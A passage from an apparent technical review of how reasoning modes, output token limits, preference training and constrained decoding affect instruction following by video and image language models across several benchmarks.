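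| Model | Instructions passed, off | Instructions passed, on | Format constraints, change in points | Content constraints, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.0% | 17.3% | +8.3 | +10.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 15.4% | 20.7% | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 (8B) | 8.6% | 11.8% | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 10.6% | 12.2% | +0.5 | −0.1 |

VideoLLaMA3's gain of 22 instructions out of 1,400 could be chance, so it is too weak to support Li and colleagues' conclusion from these results that complex tasks require reasoning. InternVL3.5-8B improved far more, and with thinking on it did about as well as the 38B model with thinking off.

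VCIFBench has no matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. Xu and colleagues tested two reasoning models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and neither did better than the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-8B. The three models come from different developers, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

### Why thinking helps in some tests and hurts in others

Part of the disagreement comes from how much room each test leaves for improvement. A model that already answers with just the option letter every time can only stay level or get worse, whereas Qwen3.5-9B failed four fifths of the instructions in Video-IFBench without explicit reasoning.

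The benchmarks also test different kinds of constraints. Some require an exact form, such as a bare letter or no commas, and thinking hurt the text models on constraints of this kind. Video-IFBench and IF-VidCap require a model to find the moment when a door opens or to leave out everyone who did not touch the ball, and reasoning can help with that. Liu and colleagues found that thinking generally improved adherence to content constraints more than to format constraints. In IF-VidCap, every model that improved by more than chance might explain also gained more on content than on format. IFEval has no video or images to interpret, so it cannot measure this benefit.

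Format scores also rose on IF-VidCap, but this need not conflict with the text results. IF-VidCap's format constraints include tables, JSON and the number of items in a list, which require a model to count or to organise the reply. Thinking helped Qwen3 and Hunyuan with such tasks, and Li, Yu and colleagues also found that reasoning helped with JSON.

All-or-nothing scores magnify modest improvements because the success rates on individual constraints multiply. On Video-IFBench's single tasks, thinking raised Qwen3.5-9B's average share of satisfied constraints by 9.3 points and its all-or-nothing score by 13.3 points.

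Other studies also suggest that thinking helps models work out what they are looking at, though most measure accuracy instead of adherence. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of decisions based on pictures and video, thinking raised the accuracy of all 13 open models on pictures and 12 of them on recorded video. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) comes closer to instruction following, because its models had to combine evidence from images into a decision that met a set of constraints. Of 195 decisions by Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 11 were valid when it gave only an answer and 94 when it reasoned first, although reasoning also overturned some answers that had been right. The thinking variant almost never delivered its final JSON, which the study links to the output limit.

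Gains on video are less reliable. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark of video understanding, found that thinking usually helped more when models also received subtitles. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained 3.8 points without subtitles and 5.8 with them, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.6 points without them. Liu and colleagues gave subtitles to the models that could not process sound, so the gains on Video-IFBench may be larger than those models would get without subtitles. Models can also reason from a mistaken view of the video. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which asks where things are in streaming video, used a judge model to classify the faults in wrong answers. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V-Flash, 60% to 80% of the faulty reasoning either cited nothing visible or described something the frames did not show.

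The prompt used to switch on thinking can also affect accuracy. In *S1Arena-MM*, some models need a slightly different prompt for thinking mode. When these models received that prompt but had to answer without writing any reasoning, their accuracy on pictures and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with the ordinary prompt. Comparing the two modes for these models therefore measures the effect of the prompt as well as the reasoning.

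### Conflicting results for InternVL3.5

None of this explains why thinking helped InternVL3.5 on IF-VidCap but not on Video-IFBench. On IF-VidCap, the 8B model gained 7.3 points and the 38B model gained 5.3. On Video-IFBench, the 8B model gained 0.5 points and the 38B model lost 1.7.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference between families depends on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good replies. If the rewards cover only correct answers, the model may learn to reason about the question and neglect the user's other conditions. They did not test this. It is plausible because InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both start from Qwen3 language models, so a difference in how well they use reasoning probably comes from later training or from how the researchers ran them. But poorly designed rewards should also have limited InternVL3.5 on IF-VidCap, where its 8B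 model gained more than any other.

Within Video-IFBench, the effect of thinking varied by instruction type, which the overall scores don't show. On single tasks, thinking lowered InternVL3.5's score at all five sizes, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. On selection instructions, it raised the 8B model's score from 10.1% to 13.7% and the 14B model's from 12.5% to 14.7%. Thinking may have helped these two models choose a branch while making them slightly worse at satisfying many constraints at once. However, most of the changes are small enough to be chance, and a general weakness with many constraints should also have appeared on IF-VidCap, whose instructions carry about six constraints each.

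Video length is another possible reason. Clips average about 20 seconds in IF-VidCap and about four minutes in Video-IFBench. Longer videos contain more events for a model to reason about and possibly recall incorrectly, and they leave less of the context window for reasoning. However, Qwen3.5 gained a great deal with reasoning on the same long videos.

An unusually weak run with thinking off could also have exaggerated the gain on IF-VidCap. With thinking on, the 8B and 38B models satisfied almost the same share of format constraints, 80.0% and 80.2%. With it off, the 8B model was seven points behind the 38B. Li and colleagues saw smaller models repeat themselves uncontrollably on some clips, and thinking may have prevented some of those failures. That would explain part of the 8B model's improvement, but the 38B model had no such format problem and still gained 6.2 points on content.

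## Output token limits and unfinished reasoning

A thinking model can work out every condition of an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it, because its reasoning usually counts towards the output token limit and can use up the tokens needed for the answer. For example, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive reasoning about pictures and video, counts reasoning towards the limit.

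### How a limit produces a missing answer

On CNSL-bench, Zhao and colleagues limited open thinking models to 8,192 tokens per reply. Suppose one of these models receives the video of the sign for "laptop". It writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then the letter of its answer. If the reasoning takes 407 tokens, the average for Qwen3-VL-8B at two frames per second, the reply is complete after about 410. But if the model keeps switching between A and C, it may reach the limit mid-sentence and be cut off. A program that looks for an answer after the marker then finds no marker and no answer, and records a malformed reply, even if the last sentence favoured A.

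Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, call it overflow when a model uses its entire output token limit on reasoning and produces no answer.

The longer the answer, the earlier the model must stop reasoning to fit it within the output limit. For a 600-token JSON block, it would have to stop by about token 7,590. Otherwise the block would be cut off before its closing brackets and fail to load, even though the model had started it correctly.

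Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested output token limits on Qwen3-8B, a text model, using school mathematics problems. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, every reply hit the limit and the average answer length was zero. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. A lenient parser can therefore cause a reply to be marked correct when the model never gave an answer. In a separate run, apparently with thinking off, accuracy rose from 51.6% at 256 tokens to 92.0% at 512, while the share of replies cut off fell from 59.2% to 3.0%.

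### Reasoning length by type of input

Zhao and colleagues report how many tokens models spent on reasoning when their answers were right and when they were wrong. The video figures here are for two frames per second:

| Model | Text, right | Text, wrong | Wrong ÷ right | Video, right | Video, wrong | Wrong ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,688 | 2,905 | 1.72 | 390 | 414 | 1.06 |
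| GLM-4.1V-9B | 179 | 304 | 1.70 | 335 | 400 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 818 | 1,755 | 2.15 | 719 | 938 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 635 | 1,837 | 2.89 | 1,093 | 1,420 | 1.30 |

Video can shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 2,046 tokens on text questions and 407 on video, while GPT-5's average rose from 759 on text to 1,245 on video. Qwen3-VL-8B is therefore most likely to reach the output token limit on text questions.

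All four models reasoned longer when they were wrong, but the difference was much smaller on video. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models reason longer about hard questions, and that poor visual understanding keeps them from recognising which videos are hard. Guessing is a simpler explanation for the weaker models. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on only 30% of the videos, so most of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which should take as much reasoning as unlucky ones. Guessing explains less of GPT-5's result. If GPT-5 guessed at random whenever it did not recognise a sign, about 29% of its right answers on video would be guesses, and removing them would raise its ratio only from 1.30 to about 1.5.

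### What an average leaves out

An average of 2,046 tokens could mean that no reply reached the 8,192-token limit, or that a quarter did and the rest contained almost no reasoning. The adherence rates narrow this down. If all of Qwen3-VL-8B's 60 or so malformed text replies had hit the limit, they would have added only about 55 tokens to the average. On video, its adherence rate rounds to 100.0%, so it had at most three failures. The limit therefore had almost no effect on this model's video results, unless the people who extracted the answers by hand accepted letters from unfinished reasoning.

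The average lengths also suggest that Zhao and colleagues counted malformed replies as wrong. Weighting the lengths for right and wrong answers by the model's accuracy gives 2,046 tokens if malformed replies count as wrong, which matches the published average, and 2,038 if they are left out. Sixty replies of 8,192 tokens would raise the average for wrong answers only from about 2,740 to 2,905, so cut-off replies cannot explain why wrong answers were so much longer than right ones.

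These calculations would be unnecessary if benchmarks published better logs. Verma recommends reporting the token limit, the distribution of reply lengths (such as the median and the highest percentiles), the share of replies that hit the limit, and the conditions that stop a reply. For thinking models, Verma also recommends counting reasoning and answer tokens separately.

A log should also show whether a model was still making progress or repeating itself when it reached the limit. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, has a separate category for replies that reach the limit while looping. It counts a reply as looping if fewer than half of the four-token sequences in its last quarter are distinct and a standard compression program can shrink the whole text to less than 15% of its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so the second test catches loops that a parser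 would record only as missing answers.

### Loops that use up the limit

A higher limit helps a model that needs more tokens to finish reasoning, but not one stuck in a loop. Twist and colleagues gave seven open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a limit of 32,000 tokens, four times the CNSL-bench limit. The models wrote programs or answered short questions about code, always choosing the most likely next token. For several pairings of model and test, more than half of the replies used all 32,000 tokens without reaching an answer.

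Loops appeared in 94% of these replies. Among replies that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, 99% had no loop. A model that starts looping therefore seldom recovers, but one that reasons at length without looping can still reach an answer. Several models often ran out of tokens even on questions that required only a brief reply.

Larger models had fewer of these failures. Twist and colleagues found that overflow fell sharply from Qwen3-8B to the 14B and 32B models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also found less looping in larger models within each family. In some families, the reasoning models looped heavily while the ordinary instruct models barely did. Both studies used text, but Qwen3-8B is also the language model inside Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, so those models could have the same weakness.

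There is direct evidence of repetition on video, though mostly of a milder kind. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VideoSTF*, tested ten models on 10,000 videos of up to three minutes, again always choosing the most likely token. They counted a reply as repetitive if any sequence of five tokens occurred more than once, which can happen in an ordinary long description. These are some of the rates:

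| Model | 8 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 8% | 11% |
| Molmo2-8B | 65% | 72% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 91% | 82% |

Loops that ran to the token limit occurred mainly in the worst models, such as Molmo2-8B and ShareGPT4Video. Molmo2-8B also starts from Qwen3-8B, so the language model alone does not determine how often a video model repeats itself. Training data may matter more. Cao and colleagues found the phrase "continues to" 41,688 times in one set of 20,000 video captions used for training, or about twice per caption.

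InternVL3.5-8B did unusually poorly on VCIFBench, where some of its text continued uncontrollably. If it tended to do this with any video, Cao and colleagues should have seen much more repetition. The low rate they found makes a fault in the VCIFBench set-up more likely, although they asked for descriptions without a list of constraints and used at most 32 frames.

A model can also return an empty reply because its input is too long. When Cao and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B 32 frames, it returned nothing because the visual tokens exceeded the length its language model could accept. A log that records only "empty" would not distinguish this failure from unfinished reasoning.

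A repetition penalty of 1.2 reduced ShareGPT4Video's rate from 82% to 27%. But Cao and colleagues found that, on another model, stronger penalties made the descriptions match the video less well. An automatic measure of the match fell by 2.7% at a penalty of 1.2 and by 5.5% at 1.3.

Fine-tuning can also cause the problem. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, describes a fine-tuned model that returned nothing on 42% of the questions and repeated itself on 51%. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on picture puzzles also fell into an endless loop.

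### More reasoning effort on video

Some proprietary models offer low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues compared them on the sign-language videos:

| Model and effort | Reasoning tokens, 2 frames per second | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens, 10 frames per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 359 | 51.9% | 394 | 53.1% |
| GPT-5, medium | 1,245 | 53.4% | 1,480 | 56.7% |
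| GPT-5, high | 2,527 | 53.1% | 2,852 | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low | 74 | 48.8% | 83 | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 746 | 48.3% | 757 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high | 718 | 48.2% | 749 | 48.6% |

GPT-5 did best at medium reasoning effort. At ten frames per second, high effort nearly doubled the amount of reasoning and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Missing answers are an unlikely cause, because Zhao and colleagues excluded malformed replies from proprietary models. But because of that exclusion, one can't tell from the accuracy figures whether high effort caused more replies to run out of tokens.

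Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy hardly changed, even though it used about ten times as many tokens at medium effort as at low. It produced slightly less reasoning at high effort than at medium, so the name of a setting doesn't reliably indicate how many tokens the model used.

Other video tests show larger gains when the questions require several steps. *VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses videos such as one of a sliding puzzle whose numbers disappear before the tiles move. A larger reasoning allowance raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 9 points on these tasks, but by less than 2.5 on four older benchmarks. On *PerceptionComp* (2026), which also requires combining several observations from a video, accuracy kept rising as the allowance grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

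The gains can also level off early. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test on very long video, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% at the minimal setting and 59.2% at low. The high setting used almost twice as many output tokens as low and scored half a point higher.

Limiting only the reasoning tokens is safer than limiting the whole reply, because it leaves room for the answer. *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026) tested Gemini models on video scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 105 reasoning tokens with a limit of 128, and 1,021 with no limit. The rest of its output was about 260 tokens in both cases.

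Even a generous limit shared by several models may be too low for some of them. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) gave proprietary models 16,384 tokens, and Grok-4 often used them all. Open models got 2,048, which was enough for the ones tested because they did no hidden reasoning. A 2,048-token limit would have cut off many of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies to the written sign questions, which averaged almost exactly that length.

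### Reasoning cut short

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested how well models solve text-only mathematics problems when a token limit interrupts their reasoning. They first measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned and 53% when it answered directly. At 30%, the scores were 7% and 47%. Grok 4.1 did much better, solving 83% with reasoning even at 10%.

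The percentages fit a set of 30 problems, so DeepSeek's result at half length would be 5 correct answers compared with 16. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads a model, but they count only correct final answers, and a missing answer lowers that count as much as a wrong one. Missing answers could explain some of the most extreme results. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0% at both 30% and 50% of its usual length when it had to reason in ordinary language.

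Twist and colleagues separated the two explanations better by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker after a set number of reasoning tokens and letting the model write an answer. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off, so incomplete reasoning was usually better than none. With a well-chosen cutoff, CodeReason-7B's accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher than when it could reason up to the full limit. OpenReason-7B, an exception, did best without any reasoning. These were different models on coding tasks, so the result does not rule out misleading reasoning in DeepSeek.

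### Several tasks in one prompt

Models also shorten their reasoning when no limit forces them to. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected text-only tasks that a model had solved three times out of three, then put up to 20 of them in one prompt. The reasoning for each task shrank according to an approximate power law:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m,

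where T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens per task when the prompt contains k tasks. The median value of m was −0.54. With ten tasks, each therefore got about 29% of the reasoning it would have received alone, so a task that normally took 2,000 tokens would get about 580.

Reasoning shrank by roughly the same share on short and long tasks, but accuracy fell mostly on the tasks that needed long reasoning. Even Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on hard science questions when it received ten at once. The output limit was not the cause, since fewer than 1% of replies reached the maximum length on most of the datasets. Forcing a model to stop early generally hurt accuracy more than when the model shortened its reasoning by the same amount on its own.

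Performance did not drop on tasks that needed little reasoning, such as questions with one-word answers. This may be why extra tasks lowered performance so little on Video-IFBench, where Gemini-3-Pro carried out about 95% of the tasks regardless of how many the instruction contained. Nobody has yet measured reasoning per task on video.

### Asking for shorter reasoning

In an early attempt to control reasoning length, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to think step by step in fewer than a given number of tokens (*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*). In one example, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens without a budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity" and suggest that the model stops following a budget it cannot meet. When they let the model estimate a suitable budget for each question, token use fell by 67% on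 average and accuracy by less than three points.

Later tests on models trained to reason show weaker control. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to stay within 256, 512 or 1,024 reasoning tokens on school mathematics problems, and it averaged 433, 667 and 735 respectively. Accuracy stayed about the same. Twist and colleagues asked their seven models to use no more than 8,000 tokens, but only OLMo3-7B exceeded that limit much less often, in 22% of replies instead of 36%.

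Asking for a different style of reasoning sometimes worked better than stating a numeric limit. When Twist and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to consider only the main inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices, its overflow rate fell from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. The same prompt and one asking for brief reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model had rarely run out of tokens without them. Inserting the end-of-reasoning marker is more reliable because it does not depend on the model following the prompt, but it requires access to the software that generates the tokens.

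## Training and prompting that improve adherence

Most failed replies on VCIFBench are complete but break one or more constraints, so a higher token limit would not fix them. Developers can instead train the model further, change how they prompt it, or restrict the tokens it may generate.

### Training on pairs of good and bad replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. For a request x with a good reply y⁺ and a bad reply y⁻, the training penalty is

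−log σ( β [ log (p_θ(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here p_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and p_ref is the probability given by an unchanged copy of the original model. The constant β controls how close the model stays to that copy, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one. The model learns from whatever distinguishes the two replies, so the choice of bad replies matters a great deal.

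Xu and colleagues made 540 training instances with the same procedure as the VCIFBench test. GPT-5.2 wrote the good replies, which then went through the benchmark's checks and revision by hand. MiniCPM-o-4.5 wrote two bad replies for each instance. For the first, it was given the task without the constraints, so its answer was plausible but ignored them. For the second, it was given the good reply and had to break one particular constraint while changing as little else as possible. If the user wanted three bullet points about a recipe, the first bad reply might be a paragraph, and the second might be the good reply's list with a fourth bullet.

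The second kind of pair isolates the constraint better. Replies in the first kind come from two different models and also differ in wording, length and accuracy, so training on them may partly teach a model to write like GPT-5.2.

After training runs of about two hours each, Qwen3-VL-8B's instruction pass rate rose from 27.1% to 33.0% (83 to 101 of the 306 instructions), and MiniCPM-o-4.5's rose from 29.4% to 36.9% (90 to 113). MiniCPM's gain is larger than chance would usually produce. Qwen's is less certain on its own, but both models improved on all four groups of constraints. Qwen gained most on style (5.6 points) and MiniCPM on structure (8.3 points), while content rose by only 3.3 points for Qwen and 2.3 for MiniCPM. Both models remained far below GPT-5.4's 52.0%.

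### Training on good replies only

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, because the model only learns to predict good replies. In their IF-VidCap study, Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 46,000 examples. To create the examples, they gave existing captions for 11,000 videos to DeepSeek-V3.1, a text model, which wrote instructions and matching replies.

| Model | Training | Benchmark | Instructions passed | Constraints satisfied |
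|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | DPO, 540 instances | VCIFBench | 27.1% → 33.0% | 74.9% → 78.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | DPO, 540 instances | VCIFBench | 29.4% → 36.9% | 74.0% → 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fine-tuning, 46,000 examples | IF-VidCap | 10.9% → 12.8% | 58.1% → 61.6% |

The improvement that Li and colleagues describe as a large margin amounts to about 26 more instructions followed out of 1,400. The model gained 5.0 points on format constraints and 1.9 on content constraints. A larger gain on format is to be expected because the teacher was not given the videos, so it could show the model how to arrange a caption's facts but not how to find new ones.

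The share of constraints satisfied rose by nearly the same amount in all three cases, 3.5 to 3.8 points, although the instruction pass rates make DPO look several times as effective with a small fraction of the data. Most of the difference in pass rates comes from the benchmarks. If constraints failed independently, Qwen3-VL-8B's gain in constraints satisfied would add about 6.4 points to its pass rate with five constraints per instruction, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's would add only about 1.6 points with six, because it starts from a much lower rate. These rough estimates are close to the actual gains of 5.9 and 1.8.

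DPO still needed far fewer examples for a similar gain per constraint. But the base models differ, and a stronger model wrote the good replies in VCIFBench, which people then revised by hand, so the training method may not be why fewer examples were enough.

### The two methods compared on pictures

He et al., who built the image benchmark VC-IFEval, tried both methods on the same two models. They kept pictures with enough visual detail, had a model write a task for each, and added constraints from ten types, such as counting objects or comparing two parts of the scene. They then removed irrelevant or contradictory constraints. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the good replies for 10,000 examples.

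For DPO, they reused these good replies. To produce the bad ones, they gave the model either the instruction with some of its constraints removed or the full instruction with a picture in which they had hidden or altered the important objects.

| Model and training | VC-IFEval | MM-IFEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 57.3% | 54.3% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.0% | 55.0% | 69.6% |
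| DPO | 66.1% | 55.8% | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, original | 50.1% | 50.2% | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DPO | 60.2% | 52.1% | 54.0% |

DPO did better than fine-tuning on every test, even though its training data was imperfect. In a check of 200 pairs, both human annotators preferred the reply meant to be better in only 80%.

Qwen's score on VC-IFEval depended heavily on how He and colleagues made the bad replies. It scored 64.4% when they removed a third of the constraints, 67.3% when they removed two thirds, and 68.8% when they removed all of them. With bad replies written without any picture, it scored only 59.3%, barely above the original model. The model therefore seems to learn more from a clear contrast in whether the reply obeys the constraints than from a contrast in what the model saw. Xu and colleagues trained on both of their kinds of bad reply together,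 so their results don't show which helped more.

Neither DPO nor fine-tuning did much harm to general image understanding. On four tests, DPO changed Qwen's scores by −0.4 to +1.1 points. Fine-tuning lowered three of the four scores by 1.1 to 1.6 points.

### Constraints that the training did not include

The gains that He and colleagues reported were much larger on VC-IFEval, which was built with the same procedure as their training data, than on the two outside tests. Xu and colleagues also tested their models on MM-IFEval, the picture benchmark that MM-IFEval-Pro revises. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 68.2% to 69.8% and MiniCPM-o-4.5 from 58.0% to 60.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 300 items about the composition of the reply. On the 100 items that depend most on the picture, Qwen passed one more and MiniCPM two fewer, so the training did not measurably improve how well the models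 used the picture.

A model can improve on familiar constraints by learning what to do for each type, without learning to check a reply against whatever the user wrote. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with IFBench, a text benchmark of 58 constraint types that do not occur in IFEval. Some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval, whereas GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. This gap does not prove overfitting, because part of it comes from IFBench's harder constraints, such as writing two statements for every question.

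Their training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several replies to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the replies that pass more likely. The training constraints included IFEval's types but none of IFBench's. All these results are for an 8-billion-parameter text model, Tülu 3:

| Training | IFEval, familiar types | IFBench, new types | AlpacaEval, general quality |
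|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, same prompts as DPO | 89.7% | 30.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, full method | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for quality | 86.1% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

On the same prompts, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 10 points on familiar constraint types but by only 1.3 on new ones, and with 300 test prompts the smaller gap could be chance. The full method still improved results on new types substantially, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of constraints helped. But generalisation was incomplete even within a type. Models trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training had covered the lower range.

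*VerIF* (2025) describes similar training with five groups of constraints. The training improved adherence to most of the constraint types in IFEval, including some outside those groups, but not to those about the reply's language or its opening and closing words.

Both video training sets use the same constraint types as their tests. Li and colleagues used the same list of constraints for both, but generated their training data with different prompts to avoid teaching the style of the test. Testing the VCIFBench-trained models on IF-VidCap or Video-IFBench would show how much of the gain carries over to other video instructions.

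Training on constraints can also damage the rest of the reply. The full method in the table lowered general quality by 12 points. In one example, the user asked how a flower shop should set its prices and wanted certain words in the answer. The model repeated those words without solving the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a bonus for replies that a second model rated highly and a deduction for those it rated poorly. This restored most of the quality but lost most of the gain on new constraints. Xu and colleagues warn of the same risk for video, where a model might learn to satisfy the form of a request at the expense of the facts.

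### Four remedies for reasoning that hurts

Li, Yu and colleagues, who found that reasoning lowered adherence in text models, tested four ways to undo the loss. The averages below come from their IFEval scores for 13 models:

| Method | Average on IFEval | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8% | None |
| Reasoning, no remedy | 58.2% | Longer replies |
| Corrected examples in the prompt | 49.3% | A longer prompt for every request |
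| Self-reflection | 62.4% | A second full pass |
| The model chooses when to reason | 57.5% | One short extra question |
| A classifier chooses when to reason | 63.1% | Training a classifier for each model |

The first remedy added three or four examples to the prompt, each pairing an instruction on which reasoning had caused a failure with a reply corrected by hand. The paper reports modest improvements, but the average fell by about nine points because several models did far worse. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, dropped from 77.3% to 44.5%. Long examples may have distracted these models from the request.

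In self-reflection, the model rereads its reasoning and answer, states whether the answer meets every constraint, and revises it if not. Self-reflection improved 10 of the 13 models on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, above its direct score of 63.6%. The two smallest general models got worse, probably because they are poor at spotting their own mistakes. On ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions, self-reflection lowered most models' scores.

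On ComplexBench, letting the model choose whether to reason improved every model's score over always reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 26.0% to 36.2%, about the same as its score without reasoning. On IFEval, the models chose to reason too often. Three Llama models scored exactly what they had scored with reasoning, which suggests that they chose it every time. Mixtral fell to 33.1%, although it scored above 50% both with and without reasoning, so something other than poor choices probably went wrong in that run.

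The classifier is a separate 7-billion-parameter model that reads the instruction and predicts whether reasoning will help. To train it, Li, Yu and colleagues had to run each target model with and without reasoning on half of the benchmark. They consider the classifier the most consistent remedy. Its predictions were usually 75% to 92% accurate, but reasoning seldom helps on IFEval, so a classifier that always predicted no benefit might be nearly as accurate. On average, the classifier did no better than turning reasoning off.

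Thinking helped the Qwen3.5 models so much on Video-IFBench that turning it off would be a poor rule for video instructions that require careful viewing. Nobody has yet tested these remedies on video. Self-reflection on video would also require processing the visual tokens twice, unless the software stored the results of the first pass.

### Decoding that permits only valid output

Constrained decoding enforces the required form while the model writes. Before each token, software gives zero probability to every token that would break the form, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If s is an allowed token and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

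P_C(s) = P(s) / Z.

Suppose a model is shown a video of the sign for "laptop" and must reply with one letter from A to D, where A is correct. It assigns 80% probability to words that would start a sentence, 8% to C, 5% to A, 4% to B and 3% to D. If decoding allows only the four letters, which total 20%, the probabilities of C, A, B and D become 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% respectively. Adherence rises from at most 20% to 100%, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 5% to 25%. C is still the most likely reply, because the restriction fixes the format without changing how the model ranks the letters.

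InternVL3.5-2B would probably benefit in the same limited way. If the letters it was forced to give were as accurate as the few it gave without being forced, its accuracy on the sign videos would rise to about 28%, barely above guessing.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the method cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same and the constraint allows the right answer, because each token of that answer keeps or gains probability. They count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. On a test of joining the last letters of several names, they let text models reason freely and constrained only the final answer. Scores rose from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

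Other studies found that accuracy fell because the required format also restricted the model's reasoning. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, which a rigid format hinders. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of tool calls, cites Ray's finding that strict decoding made every reply valid but lowered accuracy. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many replies are valid, how many are correct, and how many are valid but wrong.

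One solution is to have the model draft an answer without restrictions, then write the final version under constraints with the draft in view. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on school mathematics problems with a strict JSON format, where it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%.

Constrained decoding can also be slow. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a method that improved the prompt instead, and it was less accurate.

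Constrained decoding can force a model to output a letter, a list or JSON, but it can't enforce content constraints such as "mention only the last ten seconds". *OmniStruct* (2025) notes that it also guarantees a valid format even when the model has not fully understood the format instruction. If a benchmark used it, every model would therefore score perfectly for adherence on the sign-language questions, including models that ignore the instruction when decoding is unconstrained.
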